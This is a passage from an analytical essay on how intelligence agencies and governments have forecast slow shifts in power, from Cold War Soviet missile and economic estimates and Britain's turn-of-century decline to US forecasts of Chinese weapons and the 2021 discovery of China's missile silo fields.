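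These replies limit Wohlstetter's conclusion but don't overturn his count. The Pentagon's forecasts of Soviet launchers and bombers were persistently too low in the 1960s, while some of its forecasts of warheads and defenses were too high. For the weapons Wohlstetter counted, the actual number exceeded the Secretary's high figure 42 times out of 51. Another critic's claim in The New York Review of Books, that the Soviet threat had seldom turned out greater than the estimated worst case, therefore can't be true of those weapons.

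### Team B and the swing toward alarm

By the mid-1970s, some members of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, also believed that the national estimates had been underestimating the progress of Soviet strategic weapons, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode*. William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, refused the board's request for a competing assessment, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976. Outside experts, known as Team B, then examined the same evidence as the government's analysts.

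The best-known Team B panel, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet objectives. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprints its mandate to determine whether a good case could be made that Soviet aims were more ambitious, and therefore more threatening, than they appeared to the estimates' drafters. No parallel panel was asked to argue that the estimates were too high. Pipes's panel concentrated on what Soviet leaders wanted and did not try to assess their chances of getting it, which made its main conclusions hard to check later.

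Most of Team B's claims that could be checked have turned out to be wrong. Anne Cahn, a former arms control official, later reported that Team B had expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, when it had 235. The encyclopedia article *Team B* quotes Garthoff's judgment that virtually all of the team's criticisms of the estimate proved wrong. The Senate committee declined to judge which side was right about the Soviet Union and criticized the procedure instead.

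Forecasts of the Soviet missile force also swung upward. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), Pavel Podvig, a historian of Soviet nuclear forces, notes that some projections gave the Soviet Union up to 14,000 ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s. In the mid-1970s it was adding about 500 a year, which would have meant only 5,000 more in a decade. In a summary on the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, he concludes that the United States seriously overestimated the force's capabilities, and that the supposed period when Soviet missiles could have destroyed America's land-based missiles never existed.

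Arms Control Wonk (2012) oversimplifies when it treats Team B as the turning point between CIA estimates that were too low in the 1970s and too high in the 1980s. Some of the high projections that Podvig describes date from the 1970s. The timing also does not prove that Team B caused the change. The Soviet force had grown for a decade, so analysts would have had reason to raise their forecasts without Team B. But a panel instructed to look for underestimates was badly placed to notice when the correction had gone too far.

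### Why agencies revise slowly

An analyst who updates an estimate usually starts with the existing text. Changing a sentence requires a reason that colleagues will accept, so leaving it alone is easier. The old figure may also act as an anchor, pulling the new estimate toward it, as starting figures do in laboratory experiments. Davis (2002), a veteran CIA analyst, observed that once analysts have agreed on a judgment and repeated it often, they find it hard to weigh information that contradicts it. Throughout the year before Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, analysts repeatedly wrote that Iraq was unlikely to start a war soon. They assumed that Iraq needed several years to recover from its war with Iran, and they rarely examined that assumption.

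The estimate of Soviet military manpower shows that a number with little support may stand until a rival publishes a competing figure. In January 1960 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said that his armed forces had 3,624,000 members, while the current US estimate was 4,325,000. Allen Dulles, the CIA director, ordered a new review. CIA analysts pressed the military services to justify their figures in detail, and in many cases the services could not. The agencies then agreed that Khrushchev's number was substantially correct.

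Coordination between agencies adds another delay. According to the Wilson Center, the office that drafted the Cold War estimates usually pushed for consensus and put unresolved dissents in footnotes. The main text may therefore change only as much as the most reluctant agency will accept.

A joint forecast can change too slowly even when each agency reasons perfectly. Suppose two agencies both expect a rival to have 100 missiles, and each then receives a different weak report that justifies raising the forecast to 110. If the reports are independent, together they justify a forecast of nearly 120. But if the agencies compare only their conclusions, they will agree on 110. They can avoid this by pooling their evidence before they agree on a forecast.

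The need to justify a change can also lead analysts to keep raising the standard of proof. *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis* (Bruce, 2016) reprints an essay in which Davis retells a supervisor's account of the 1973 war. The supervisor's analysts decided not to worry until they saw a certain development, X. When X happened, they decided to wait for Y, and then for Z. By the time they saw Z, the war had begun. The supervisor told this story ten years later and may have tidied it up, but it describes a danger for anyone watching a slow trend. Analysts could reduce that danger by writing down in advance what they would do if X happened.

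Agencies also correct for their last famous mistake. Wohlstetter thought that the public exposure of the missile gap as an overestimate encouraged the low forecasts of the 1960s. He traced that overestimate to an earlier underestimate, when analysts had expected the first Soviet ICBM test later than it happened. An agency that corrects this way can revise its estimates too slowly within each period and still swing between opposite errors over several decades.

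The evidence for these causes comes mostly from insiders' recollections and a few well-documented cases, and it does not show how much each cause contributes. The coordination process cannot be the whole explanation, since Nordhaus found that economic forecasts were also revised slowly.

### Broader audits of accuracy

The CIA began trying to grade its estimates in the 1950s. *How Good Is Your Batting Average?* (Marchio, 2016) found that the agencies completed nearly 150 "validity studies" between 1955 and 1962. Most concluded that the main judgments had held up, but they gave no percentages, and Marchio could find no standard method for deciding whether a judgment was right. The 1958 study of Soviet estimates is the most relevant to gradual change. Abbot Smith, Kent's deputy, wrote that the most important wrong estimates, all of them political, came from "resistance to the idea that change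 and development would occur" in the Soviet bloc.

Smith later lost faith in scoring estimates, and in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* he tried to explain why his answers to questions about the agencies' accuracy were so unsatisfactory. As Marchio recounts, Smith thought a full audit would have to assess about 25,000 judgments, many of them conditional and many too easy to deserve credit. In the 1970s, officials kept a running score of political forecasts for one year but never resolved half of the events. The CIA's review of its 1967 estimates, *1967's Estimative Record*, acknowledges that its own assessments were subjective.

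David Mandel and Alan Barnes avoided some of these problems in *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa. The analysts' unit had assigned numerical probabilities to its judgments, so the researchers did not have to guess what "likely" meant. They measured discrimination, which is how well analysts separate events that happen from those that don't, and calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match actual frequencies. Events that well-calibrated analysts call 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time.

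Both measures were very good. The remaining calibration error was mainly underconfidence, since events that analysts considered likely happened even more often than they had predicted, and events they considered unlikely happened even less often. Underconfidence was greater for harder forecasts and for those that mattered more to policy. Conservative updating could explain it, but so could a reasonable fear of overstating a case to a minister. The study can't distinguish these explanations because it compared forecasts with outcomes and did not track how analysts revised the same forecast. We can also infer little from its good results about forecasts of a rival's arsenal ten years ahead.

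*Small Steps to Accuracy* (2020), by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues, examined how forecasters revised their estimates. It used more than 400,000 predictions from a four-year tournament in which volunteers estimated the chances of political and economic events around the world. The tournament had almost 500 questions, and participants could change their answers as often as they liked. The most accurate forecasters updated often and by small amounts. Less accurate ones tended to confirm their original answers or make rare, large changes.

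Forecasters who made small changes owed much of their advantage to better initial forecasts, which needed less correction, so this result does not show that a poor forecaster would improve by taking smaller steps. It does show that small revisions are not a fault in themselves. An analyst who receives weak evidence every week should make a small change every week, sometimes up and sometimes down. The fault that Nordhaus's test detects is revising in a predictable direction. Ten upward steps of 2 points are correct if each responded to fresh news, but they are a warning sign if the analyst could have justified most of the rise at the beginning.

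Historians can easily conclude that a forecaster was too slow when he wasn't, because they study threats that came true. Suppose a perfect forecaster considers 100 possible threats and gives each a 20 percent chance. Twenty materialize, and the forecaster's probability for each of those rises by 80 points. The other eighty fade, and their probabilities fall by 20 points each. The rises and falls cancel across all 100, but anyone who examines only the twenty real threats will see mostly upward revisions. The Soviet missile buildup of the 1960s attracts attention partly because it was so large, so some of the low forecasts of it may reflect this selection.

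### What declassified records leave out

Governments choose which forecasts to release. Halperin and Stone complained that the Pentagon had declassified the launcher numbers Wohlstetter used but not the parts of the same statements about other aspects of Soviet and Chinese forces. They requested the rest under the Freedom of Information Act. If a researcher tests only the released forecasts, the results may reflect which ones officials chose to declassify.

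The "actual" numbers can be uncertain too. Wohlstetter had no Soviet figures, so he compared the forecasts with later US estimates of what the Soviet Union had deployed. Satellites let analysts count missile silos fairly well, but were less useful for measuring accuracy or the number of warheads on a missile. The same difficulty affects newer series, such as the Pentagon's estimates of Chinese warheads.

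A forecast can also change the event it predicts. Nitze believed that the United States put multiple warheads on its missiles partly because it expected large Soviet missile defenses, and that the Soviet Union then gave up on those defenses because they would not have worked against the new warheads. If he was right, the American forecast was too high partly because Washington acted on it. Marchio found the same problem in the 1961 review of estimates on India. A change in US policy, perhaps prompted by an estimate, sometimes prevented what the analysts had predicted.

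A finished estimate rarely records why a number stayed the same. Drafts, meeting notes and private briefings might show that an analyst proposed a higher figure and lost the argument, or that nobody proposed one. Both histories produce the same published series, but better handling of dissent would have helped only in the first. Successful warnings are also hard to find in the record. Davis wrote in 2002 that neither the CIA's analysts nor their critics kept a scorecard of them.

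## Historical studies of how states perceive slow shifts in power

Historians can check the old missile forecasts against later satellite counts, but no count can settle how powerful one state was relative to another, because power has many components and people disagree about how to weigh them. In *The Weary Titan* (1988), Friedberg complains that theorists of international politics mostly skipped this problem. Some assumed that states respond to the distribution of power but didn't ask how leaders find out what it is. Others modeled arms races in which both sides watch one agreed number, such as military spending, although figures on foreign military spending are often unreliable. Hans Morgenthau, who took the difficulty seriously, concluded that assessing power comes down to "a series of hunches".

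A country can also lose ground to a rival while all its own figures improve. If its economy starts at twice the size of the rival's and grows by 2 percent a year while the rival's grows by 4, it will reach a new high every year, but after 25 years it will be only about 1.2 times as large. Ministries rarely calculate that ratio, because each tracks the measure it needs for its own work, such as tax receipts or the number of ships. Rose (1998), in *Neoclassical Realism and Theories of Foreign Policy*, reviews a group of books that start from this difficulty. According to these books, leaders act on their perceptions of relative power, so a country's policy may depart from the material trend for years.

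### Britain from 1895 to 1905

Friedberg studied Britain at the turn of the twentieth century, when it still had the largest navy and empire but other countries were catching up. He examined trade, finance, sea power and land power separately, because different officials were responsible for each. He concluded that Britain's leaders were slow to recognize the change, partly because they relied on simple but misleading indicators.

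The British judged their economic strength by the value of foreign trade. Joseph Chamberlain, who had just resigned as colonial secretary to campaign for tariffs, said in October 1903 that exports had risen by only £22 million in thirty years, while the population had grown by about 30 percent. His opponents replied that his starting year, 1872, had been a boom year with unusually high prices. Both sides were arguing about the baseline, but export totals would not have shown what Britain was selling, whichever year they started from. Coal and cotton cloth kept the total up while Germany and the United States moved ahead in steel, chemicals and electrical equipment. American output per person overtook Britain's in the 1890s, according to Works in Progress' *The decline and fall of Britain*, but economists worked that out only later.

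The tariff campaign did not produce agreement on whether British industry was declining. Chamberlain had tied the claim of decline to an unpopular remedy, so opponents of the tariff had a reason to reject the claim as well. The free-trade Liberals won the election of 1906 by a landslide.

The Treasury judged financial strength by the level of peacetime taxes and debt. It wanted both low so that the government could raise them in a war. The Boer War of 1899 to 1902, which Britain fought against two small republics in southern Africa, cost more than £200 million and pushed income tax from about 3 percent to a little over 6 percent. Ministers concluded that the country was close to its limit and pressed the army and navy to economize. This indicator made Britain look weaker than it was. The standard rate of income tax reached 30 percent by the end of the First World War, so the limit of 1902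 had been mainly political.

The Admiralty judged naval strength by comparing numbers of battleships. The two-power standard of 1889 required Britain to have at least as many as the next two largest navies combined, then those of France and Russia. The standard did not account for where the ships were, so as Japan and the United States built modern fleets, Britain could meet it and still be outnumbered in the Pacific or the Caribbean. Lord Selborne, the minister in charge of the navy, foresaw the problem and wrote privately in 1901 that the Americans could easily afford a larger navy than Britain's if they chose to build one.

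Britain allied with Japan in 1902, withdrew forces from North America and concentrated its battleships nearer home. Friedberg titled his chapter on the subject "The Surrender of Worldwide Supremacy". Britain still met its two-power standard on paper, which required a fleet at least as strong as the next two combined, because the Admiralty left the United States out of the comparison. Anyone who followed only that measure could have missed Britain's loss of supremacy.

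On land, Britain worried most about a Russian advance through Afghanistan toward India. Planners estimated how many soldiers Russia's new Central Asian railways could carry to the frontier, and how many Britain would have to send in reply. The British figure rose from 30,000 to well over 100,000 within a few years, more than the army could supply without conscription. These calculations gave an upper limit for what the railways could carry, but they did not show whether Russia intended to attack or whether its government could survive a long war. Japan's victory over Russia in 1905 relieved the fear before Britain had solved the troop shortage.

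### Gradual adjustment and shocks

Friedberg used these episodes to compare two accounts of how governments change their minds. In one, officials keep a running estimate of relative power and adjust policy as the estimate changes. In the other, they keep an outdated view until a crisis forces them to abandon it. Neither account fits Britain well. Views of naval and Indian defense changed over several years as planners updated their counts of ships and railway lines, and the Boer War sped up a change in financial policy that Treasury ministers had already been urging. In each department a few well-placed people, such as Selborne, recognized the problem early and spent years persuading colleagues.

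The departments also reached different conclusions at different times. Britain set up a Committee of Imperial Defence in 1902 to coordinate the army and navy, but had no comparable body to consider industry, taxation and defense together. One minister could therefore believe that the country was nearly bankrupt while another thought its trade had never been better.

Friedberg studied one country in one decade, and he chose Britain knowing that it did decline. His evidence is strong on what officials measured and wrote to one another, but weaker on whether better measurement would have led to better policy, since Britain's arrangements with Japan, the United States and France served it fairly well in the following years.

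### Russia before 1914

Unlike British officials, who watched their own country decline, German officials before the First World War saw a rival, Russia, rising, and their reaction helped to cause the war. William Wohlforth's *The Perception of Power* (1987) collects what the governments of the time thought about Russian strength. Roads to the Great War's *Germany's View of Russia on the Eve of War* (2021) reproduces his passage on Berlin, which shows that German leaders thought Russia was weak at the time but increasingly feared what it would become.

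During the Bosnian crisis of 1908–09 and in 1912, German civilian and military leaders judged that Russia was in no condition to fight. In October 1913 the Kaiser told the Austrian foreign minister that Russia would be no worry for the next six years, citing a remark by the Tsar. Russia then adopted a four-year rearmament plan, the Great Program. In May 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, said that Russia would finish arming in two or three years. He saw no alternative to a preventive war while Germany could still "more or less" match its enemies.

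Historians often say that Moltke and others overrated Russia's growth. Russia's armies lost heavily to Germany from the first month of the war, and the monarchy fell in March 1917, the year the Great Program was due to finish. Some British officials had also overrated it. Arthur Nicolson, the senior official at the Foreign Office, thought Russia was becoming so powerful that Britain had to do almost anything to keep its friendship.

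But Moltke's dates were not absurd. *The Perception of Power* cites a later remark by Russia's war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, that even with French support Russia would remain inferior to Germany and Austria until 1917 or 1918. That implies the balance would change only slightly later than Moltke feared. Nobody can test his forecast, because the war he recommended interrupted Russia's growth. His clearest error was to treat an uncertain projection as a reason to fight at once. Even a correct projection would not have shown that Russia meant to attack.

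Wohlforth also used the record to criticize political scientists who measure past power with indexes of population, industry and armed forces. One such study found that the balance moved in favor of Russia, France and Britain between 1905 and 1910. Leaders at the time thought the balance was most disturbed in 1905, when Russia was defeated and in revolution, and only began to recover in 1910. Another study gave Russia 18 percent of the great powers' capabilities. Wohlforth calculated that giving Russia 10 percent and Germany the difference would raise the index of power concentration from 0.208, close to its lowest value, to 0.244, close to its average of 0.250. A finding about whether equality of power leads to war could therefore depend on how a researcher scored one country.

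### The Soviet economy

American analysts of the Soviet economy faced the opposite problem, since for most of the Cold War the slow change they had to notice was a decline. The CIA at first overrated Soviet growth. In 1959 its director, Allen Dulles, told Congress that Soviet industry might grow by 8 or 9 percent a year for another decade and bring the Soviet economy dangerously close to America's by 1970. In January 1964 the agency reported that growth of the whole economy had fallen below 2.5 percent in 1962 and 1963. Bad harvests explained much of the drop, and growth later recovered only partly.

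Marc Trachtenberg's *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War* (2018) traces how analysts came to see the Soviet economic slowdown as permanent. The Soviet Union had relied on adding workers and machines rather than getting more out of the ones it had. The Harvard economist Abram Bergson pointed out that this could not go on indefinitely. If investment stays at the same share of national income, the stock of machines and buildings eventually grows no faster than income. Since the workforce was growing slowly, the Soviets could keep up their old pace only by investing an ever larger share of income, which would leave less for consumers or the army. The alternative was to raise productivity, but productivity growth was disappearing.

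| Estimate of annual productivity growth | 1950s | 1960s | 1970s | 1980s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIA, 1967 | 2.8% (late 1950s) | 0.6% (early 1960s) | | |
| Bergson, 1973 | 1.7% (1950–58) | 0.7% (1958–67) | | |
| CIA, 1977 | | | −0.6% (early 1970s) | |
| Easterly and Fischer, 1995 | 2.8% | 0.8% | 0.1% | −0.2% (1980–87) |

William Easterly and Stanley Fischer made the last of these estimates after the Soviet Union collapsed, and it shows much the same decline as the earlier ones. The CIA also forecast in 1977 that Soviet growth would slow to between 2 and 3.5 percent a year in the 1980s. It later estimated that growth in the first half of that decade was about 1.8 percent a year. The forecast was slightly too high, but the CIA had correctly predicted a marked slowdown.

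The agency's first explanation of the slowdown was wrong. In 1964 it mainly blamed higher military spending, which the Soviets could have reversed. By 1970 its analysts had dropped this explanation, because the economy had grown fastest when defense took a larger share of output. They estimated that share at about 15 percent during the Korean War and 9 percent by 1960–61.

However, their figures for the defense burden were too low. *Rubles, Dollars, and Power* (2018), an essay on the dispute, recounts that in 1976 the agency obtained new information and raised its estimate from 6–8 percent of output to 11–13 percent. Most of the revision reflected higher costs rather than more weapons, which implied that Soviet industry was less efficient than analysts had believed. Robert Gates, who ran the CIA's analysis in the early 1980s, suspected that the true burden was between 25 and 40 percent but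 could not prove it.

The Soviet state set the prices of military goods by decree, and factories had reasons to misreport their output. Some also met their targets by lowering quality, as when glassmakers with targets in square meters made thinner glass. An analyst who accepted the official figures would have been too optimistic, but any particular discount would have been hard to defend.

### Did the CIA fail?

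In 1990, the year before the Soviet Union collapsed, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan accused the CIA of overstating the size and growth of the Soviet economy for decades, and he wanted to abolish the agency. He wrote that the Soviet economy was thought to be about three times as large as it turned out to be, and that the intelligence agencies "kept reporting that the economy was soaring".

The accusation about growth is wrong for the years after the early 1960s. The CIA repeatedly reported that the Soviet economy was slowing, and newspapers covered its findings. In 1984 it estimated that Soviet output had fallen from 58 percent of America's in 1975 to 55 percent. Trachtenberg notes that Moynihan's own 1979 article, which foresaw a Soviet breakdown, used economic figures much like the CIA's. The accusation about size has more merit, since the estimates were probably too high, but Trachtenberg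 considers the evidence for a threefold error weak. Angus Maddison, a leading authority on historical national accounts, judged in 1998 that the CIA's growth estimates were the best available.

Andrew Marshall, who had directed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment for four decades, and Abram Shulsky make a better criticism in *Assessing Sustainability of Command Economies and Totalitarian Regimes* (2018). They accept that analysts saw growth slowing, but object that the numbers "did not convey any sense of crisis". An economy whose growth rate slips from 5 percent to 4 and then to 2 is still growing, so an official could read each new figure without concluding that the system was in danger. They recommend also using émigrés' accounts and evidence about living standards.

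Some of that evidence existed. In 1980 the demographers Christopher Davis and Murray Feshbach reported that Soviet infant mortality had risen by more than 50 percent in the 1970s, which had not happened in any other industrial country. The CIA paid little attention to such figures. Moynihan based his 1979 prediction partly on them, so he may have been right about the breakdown because he looked at a different indicator.

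Stansfield Turner, who ran the CIA under President Carter, gave evidence for both sides. In 1979 he told Congress that low growth might squeeze Soviet resources "to the point where something has to give", but in 1991 he wrote that neither he nor his analysts had concluded "that eventually something had to give". *Rubles, Dollars, and Power* finds the two accounts of the agency's work closer than they look, and examines how presidents used that work. In 1977 an adviser wrote to Carter that long-term economic problems might for the first time affect Soviet foreign policy, and Carter noted in the margin that this "may be most important of all". Reagan called the Soviet Union an economic basket case in his diary in 1985.

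The record therefore does not support the charge that the agency missed the decline or that nobody passed the warning on. The agency did underrate the defense burden until 1976, and it didn't predict the collapse. It probably could not have, because the collapse depended partly on reforms that Mikhail Gorbachev had not yet chosen. Some of the agency's defenders have a stake in the answer. Gates, for instance, writes in a CIA collection of documents that the agency "performed admirably" overall, and adds that others disagree.

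### Do declining powers usually adjust in time?

Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent doubt that great powers are generally slow to respond to decline. In "Graceful Decline?" (2011), they looked for every case since 1870 in which a great power fell in rank by economic output and stayed down for at least five years, and found eighteen. In eleven to fifteen of these cases (61 to 83 percent), depending on how they judged the doubtful ones, the country retrenched, meaning that it cut military spending or commitments abroad, or relied more on allies. Countries that fell faster tended to retrench more.

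This evidence is valuable because MacDonald and Parent selected their cases for decline rather than for failure. But they measure response time from the point when one country's output passes another's, which may be decades after the gap began to close. A government could therefore ignore a rival's growth for thirty years, cut its commitments soon after being overtaken, and still be counted as responding promptly. Their cases include Britain in 1872, when the United States passed it, and in 1908, when Germany did. The decade Friedberg studied falls between those dates.

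Retrenchment also does not show that leaders had perceived the decline. They may have cut the army because a war had ended or because the treasury was empty. Output is a rough measure of power, since a populous but poor country can rank high. Economists reconstructed most of the output figures long afterwards, so the leaders never saw them.

MacDonald and Parent report that six of the fifteen countries that may have retrenched later regained their rank, while none of the other three did. Three cases are too few to say much about whether retrenchment helps. If it had no effect and the six recoveries were spread at random over the eighteen cases, the chance that none fell among those three would be about 27 percent.

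Friedberg's account of Britain and MacDonald and Parent's account can both be right, because Friedberg studied what officials understood, while MacDonald and Parent studied what the country did. Britain gave up its naval position in the Americas and the Far East while it still claimed to meet the two-power standard, so its policy changed more than its official measure of power did.

### What leaders and intelligence services look at

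Keren Yarhi-Milo's *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) compares how leaders and intelligence services judged a rival's intentions, using British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and American views of the Soviet Union during Carter's and Reagan's presidencies. She found that leaders gave most weight to vivid evidence, especially their own meetings with the other side, and interpreted it through the theories they already held. Intelligence services concentrated on the rival's military forces, which they had the staff and equipment to count.

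Leaders' reliance on personal impressions and intelligence agencies' reliance on weapons counts can both mislead. After first meeting Hitler in 1938, Neville Chamberlain believed that Hitler would keep his word. Reagan's meetings with Gorbachev convinced him, more accurately, that Soviet aims were changing, while American intelligence agencies continued to stress Soviet weapons programs that had not yet shrunk. Yarhi-Milo studied intentions rather than power, and only three episodes, so her findings apply to slow shifts in power only by extension. If they do apply, both leaders and agencies will probably pay too little attention to a trend such as falling productivity, because it is not vivid and does not appear in a count of missiles.

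### Does policy change only after a disaster?

In *Paradigm Shifts in Security Strategy*, Johnson and Madin argue that states tend to adapt to new threats only after a disaster. They give five reasons. People respond weakly to dangers they have not experienced, and psychological biases such as overconfidence favor existing policy. Powerful leaders entrench their own preferences, bureaucracies protect their routines, and politicians gain few votes by spending on a threat the public cannot see.

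They tested the idea on seven turning points in American security policy since the Second World War, taken from a US Air War College list. For each one, they asked whether a disaster had come first, whether the disaster was unexpected, and whether the country was unprepared. They report that all seven fit, with three partial exceptions. Officials had partly expected the growth of Soviet influence in postwar Europe, and they had expected the war in Vietnam but not its cost. The collapse of the Soviet Union was a disaster only for the Soviet Union, although Iraq invaded Kuwait at about the same time.

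The test is weaker than that result suggests, partly because some of the "disasters" were gradual. The disasters Johnson and Madin list include the spread of Soviet influence in Europe, which they say led to the Truman Doctrine and the Marshall Plan, and communist expansion in Asia, which they say led to the escalation in Vietnam. In both cases the United States was responding to a trend, which their theory says states seldom do. They also date Kennedy's military buildup from 1961 but list the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 among its causes.

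A list of dramatic policy changes also leaves out governments that adjusted a little every year, because no single year looks like a turning point. Johnson and Madin call their exercise a "minitest" and accept that change can occur without disaster, most often in powerful, innovative democracies paying attention to the threat. A fairer test would list growing threats, including those that faded, and record what each government did about them. Britain's alliance with Japan would count against their theory, since the Royal Navy had not lost a battle when Selborne recommended it.

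## The case of China's military modernization and the 2021 missile silos

Unlike Britain's decline and the Soviet slowdown, China's military rise is still going on, but some American forecasts of it are now old enough to check. US officials have admitted that China produced several conventional weapons sooner than they expected. Their forecasts of its nuclear arsenal have sometimes been too high and sometimes too low.

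### Four weapons with a reputation for surprise

*Indigenous Weapons Development in China's Military Modernization* (Chang and Dotson, 2012) examines four Chinese weapons that commentators had described as surprises: the Yuan-class diesel submarine, an anti-satellite missile, the DF-21D ballistic missile for attacking aircraft carriers, and the J-20 stealth fighter. Staff of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, wrote the report. It uses public documents to compare American forecasts with what China then did. The table gives the main dates. The date the J-20 entered service comes from later Chinese announcements.

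| Weapon | Forecast | What happened | Verdict on the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan submarine | Pentagon, 2003: in 2010 China would have attack submarines of three existing classes | Photograph of a new class in July 2004; in service in 2006 | Missed it |
| Anti-satellite missile | Pentagon, 2003: in the field between 2005 and 2010 | Destroyed a satellite in January 2007 | About right |
| DF-21D missile | Private analyst, 2009: first operational in 2012 | US admiral called it operational in December 2010 | Over a year too late |
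| J-20, first flight | Published sources: 2012 | January 2011 | About a year too late |
| J-20, in service | US naval intelligence, 1997: 2015 | 2017–18 | Two or three years too early |
| J-20, in service | Defense Secretary Robert Gates, 2009: not before 2020 | 2017–18 | At least two years too late |
| J-20, in service | US intelligence, 2010: around 2018 | 2017–18 | About right |

American officials apparently did not expect the Yuan submarine, although they had some clues. The Pentagon's 2002 report on China's forces implied that newer Chinese submarines would have air-independent propulsion, which lets a diesel boat stay underwater for up to several weeks. Chinese publications had discussed the technology too.

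The anti-satellite missile mainly surprised people outside the government. American analysts knew of all four tests China carried out between September 2004 and January 2007. Some private experts had doubted that China was serious, and Chang and Dotson suspect that Beijing's public opposition to weapons in space misled them.

How early China's DF-21D anti-ship missile arrived depends on whether an initial capability counts as arrival. US naval intelligence had publicly discussed China's interest in such a missile since 2004, but no government agency published a date for it. In August 2010 private analysts thought an operational missile was still some way off. That December the American commander in the Pacific announced that China had one, but he meant only an initial capability. China had not tested the missile against a moving ship at sea, and in 2011 a Chinese general said it was still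 in development.

The J-20's first public flight took place while Gates was visiting Beijing and made his 2009 forecast look foolish, though he had since explained that he meant China would have far fewer such aircraft than the United States. The early first flight did not mean that the finished fighter would be early. Erickson (2011) saw a substantial possibility that China would beat the 2018 date, and it did, by a few months at most. Cheung (2011), in *The J-20 Fighter Aircraft and the State of China’s Defense Science, Technology*, correctly expected the aircraft to need another five to ten years.

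Days before that flight, Vice Admiral David Dorsett, the head of US naval intelligence, told reporters that the J-20 was "not a surprise". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, earlier Pentagon estimates had put such a prototype five to ten years away, and Dorsett did not directly address the discrepancy. He conceded that the United States had been "pretty consistent in underestimating" how soon Chinese weapons became operational. Gates acknowledged the same month that intelligence analysts had sometimes underestimated the pace of China's modernization.

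These admissions are better evidence of a general pattern than the four cases. Chang and Dotson chose weapons that people already called surprises, so they could not measure how often American forecasts were right, or how many Chinese weapons arrived late or not at all. Even Dorsett said his analysts had been accurate about a great deal and had underestimated "a handful of things".

Newspapers nevertheless treated Chang and Dotson's study as proof of a general failure. Fravel (2012), in *Measuring (China's) Military Modernization*, quotes one story's claim that the United States had been "blinded by Beijing" and contrasts such claims with the study itself, which mainly found "no universal trends" in the government's public analysis. But the newspapers had some basis for their reading, because Chang and Dotson wrote in their introduction that Chinese weapons had consistently developed faster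 than officials and analysts expected.

### Judging Chinese industry by its past

Chang and Dotson list several causes of the low forecasts, and the four cases support two of them particularly well. One is secrecy. China published very little about its submarine force and, according to a newspaper report that the US government has not confirmed, built the first Yuan boat in an underground facility. Secrecy only partly explains the low forecasts, because analysts could have learned more from Chinese technical journals. But in 2012 the United States still had too few analysts who could read Chinese and held security clearances.

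The other cause was that analysts were slow to update their views of Chinese industry. China's arms factories made little progress in the 1980s and early 1990s, and many Americans expected this to continue. As late as 2001, *U.S. News & World Report* described a "decrepit industrial base". By then China had begun to reform its arms companies, and its civilian shipyards and electronics firms were learning modern methods by producing for the world market. Arms makers in the same industries benefited. No single contract or factory showed how much they had improved, and analysts who judged a new weapon by the old record would have expected it to arrive later than it did. Someone who judges Chinese AI by China's record of ten years ago could make a similar mistake.

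Military spending provided a clearer indicator, but only when measured in constant dollars rather than as a share of national output. Figures that Chang and Dotson adapt from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) show Chinese military spending staying between 1.8 and 2.1 percent of national output from 2000 to 2009. In constant dollars, it rose from $31 billion to $99 billion, or by about 14 percent a year. The economy was growing so fast that the military budget roughly tripled while its share of output stayed steady.

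Some old assumptions still held in 2011. China had trouble making high-performance jet engines, as skeptics had expected. Analysts who had raised all their forecasts would have been wrong about engines.

Congress had suspected for years that the CIA was underestimating China. In 1999 the House intelligence committee directed the agency to expose its China analysts to "contrary thinking", and a commission led by retired general John Tilelli then reviewed their work. Its July 2001 report reportedly criticized the agency for playing down China's military threat. Unnamed intelligence officials complained that such reviews intimidated analysts and risked politicizing their judgments.

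The review resembled the Team B exercise, but the weapons China unveiled over the next ten years supported Tilelli's commission more than later events supported Team B. But the commission never published its report, so outsiders cannot check which of its criticisms were right.

### How researchers found the silos

For decades China kept only about 20 ICBM silos, all for an old liquid-fueled missile, the DF-5. In the summer of 2021, private researchers and an Air Force research institute found that China was building more than ten times as many.

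The search began when Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists, a private research group, saw a short video of a missile exercise on Chinese state television. He matched features in the video to satellite images and found an unknown training area of about 1,000 square kilometers near Jilantai in Inner Mongolia, as a colleague recounts on the website of the Carnegie Corporation of New York. China was building a few silos of a new kind there, and later covered some with inflatable domes like those used over tennis courts in winter. The domes kept out the desert weather and hid the work from satellites, but they also gave researchers a distinctive shape to look for elsewhere.

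Satellite photographs detailed enough to show a silo cover only about 30 square miles each, so it would take more than 120,000 of them to cover China once. Decker Eveleth, a researcher then about to join the Middlebury Institute in California as a student, used images from the company Planet that were less sharp but covered wide areas almost every day. Lewis and Eveleth, in *Chinese ICBM Silos*, describe what he found near Yumen, in Gansu province:

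- 120 construction sites spread over some 700 square miles, each about 3 kilometers from its nearest neighbor
- shelters like those at Jilantai, with circular excavations visible at some sites before the shelters went up
- probable launch-control centers, each with trenches, presumably for cables, running to ten of the sites.

The Washington Post reported the find on June 30, 2021. Lewis and Eveleth had at first said that construction began after February of that year, but older images showed earlier work that they had overlooked. Lendon reported for CNN that they had compared the latest week's images with those of the previous four months. That baseline was too short for a project that had begun in March 2020. The first 11 shelters at Yumen were also solid buildings, so someone searching only for domes would have missed them.

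Matt Korda, Kristensen's colleague, found the second field near Hami, 380 kilometers to the northwest. The Federation of American Scientists' *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field* estimates about 110 silos there, but builders had put domes over only 14 sites and cleared ground for 19 more. Korda and Kristensen inferred the rest from the outline of the grid. Rod Lee of the Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute found a third field near Ordos in Inner Mongolia, in images from the European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites. His *PLA Likely Begins Construction of an Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Silo Site* counts 29 sites. Lee expected at least 30 to 36 silos, because China usually deploys launchers in multiples of six.

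| Field | Construction began | Public disclosure | Delay |
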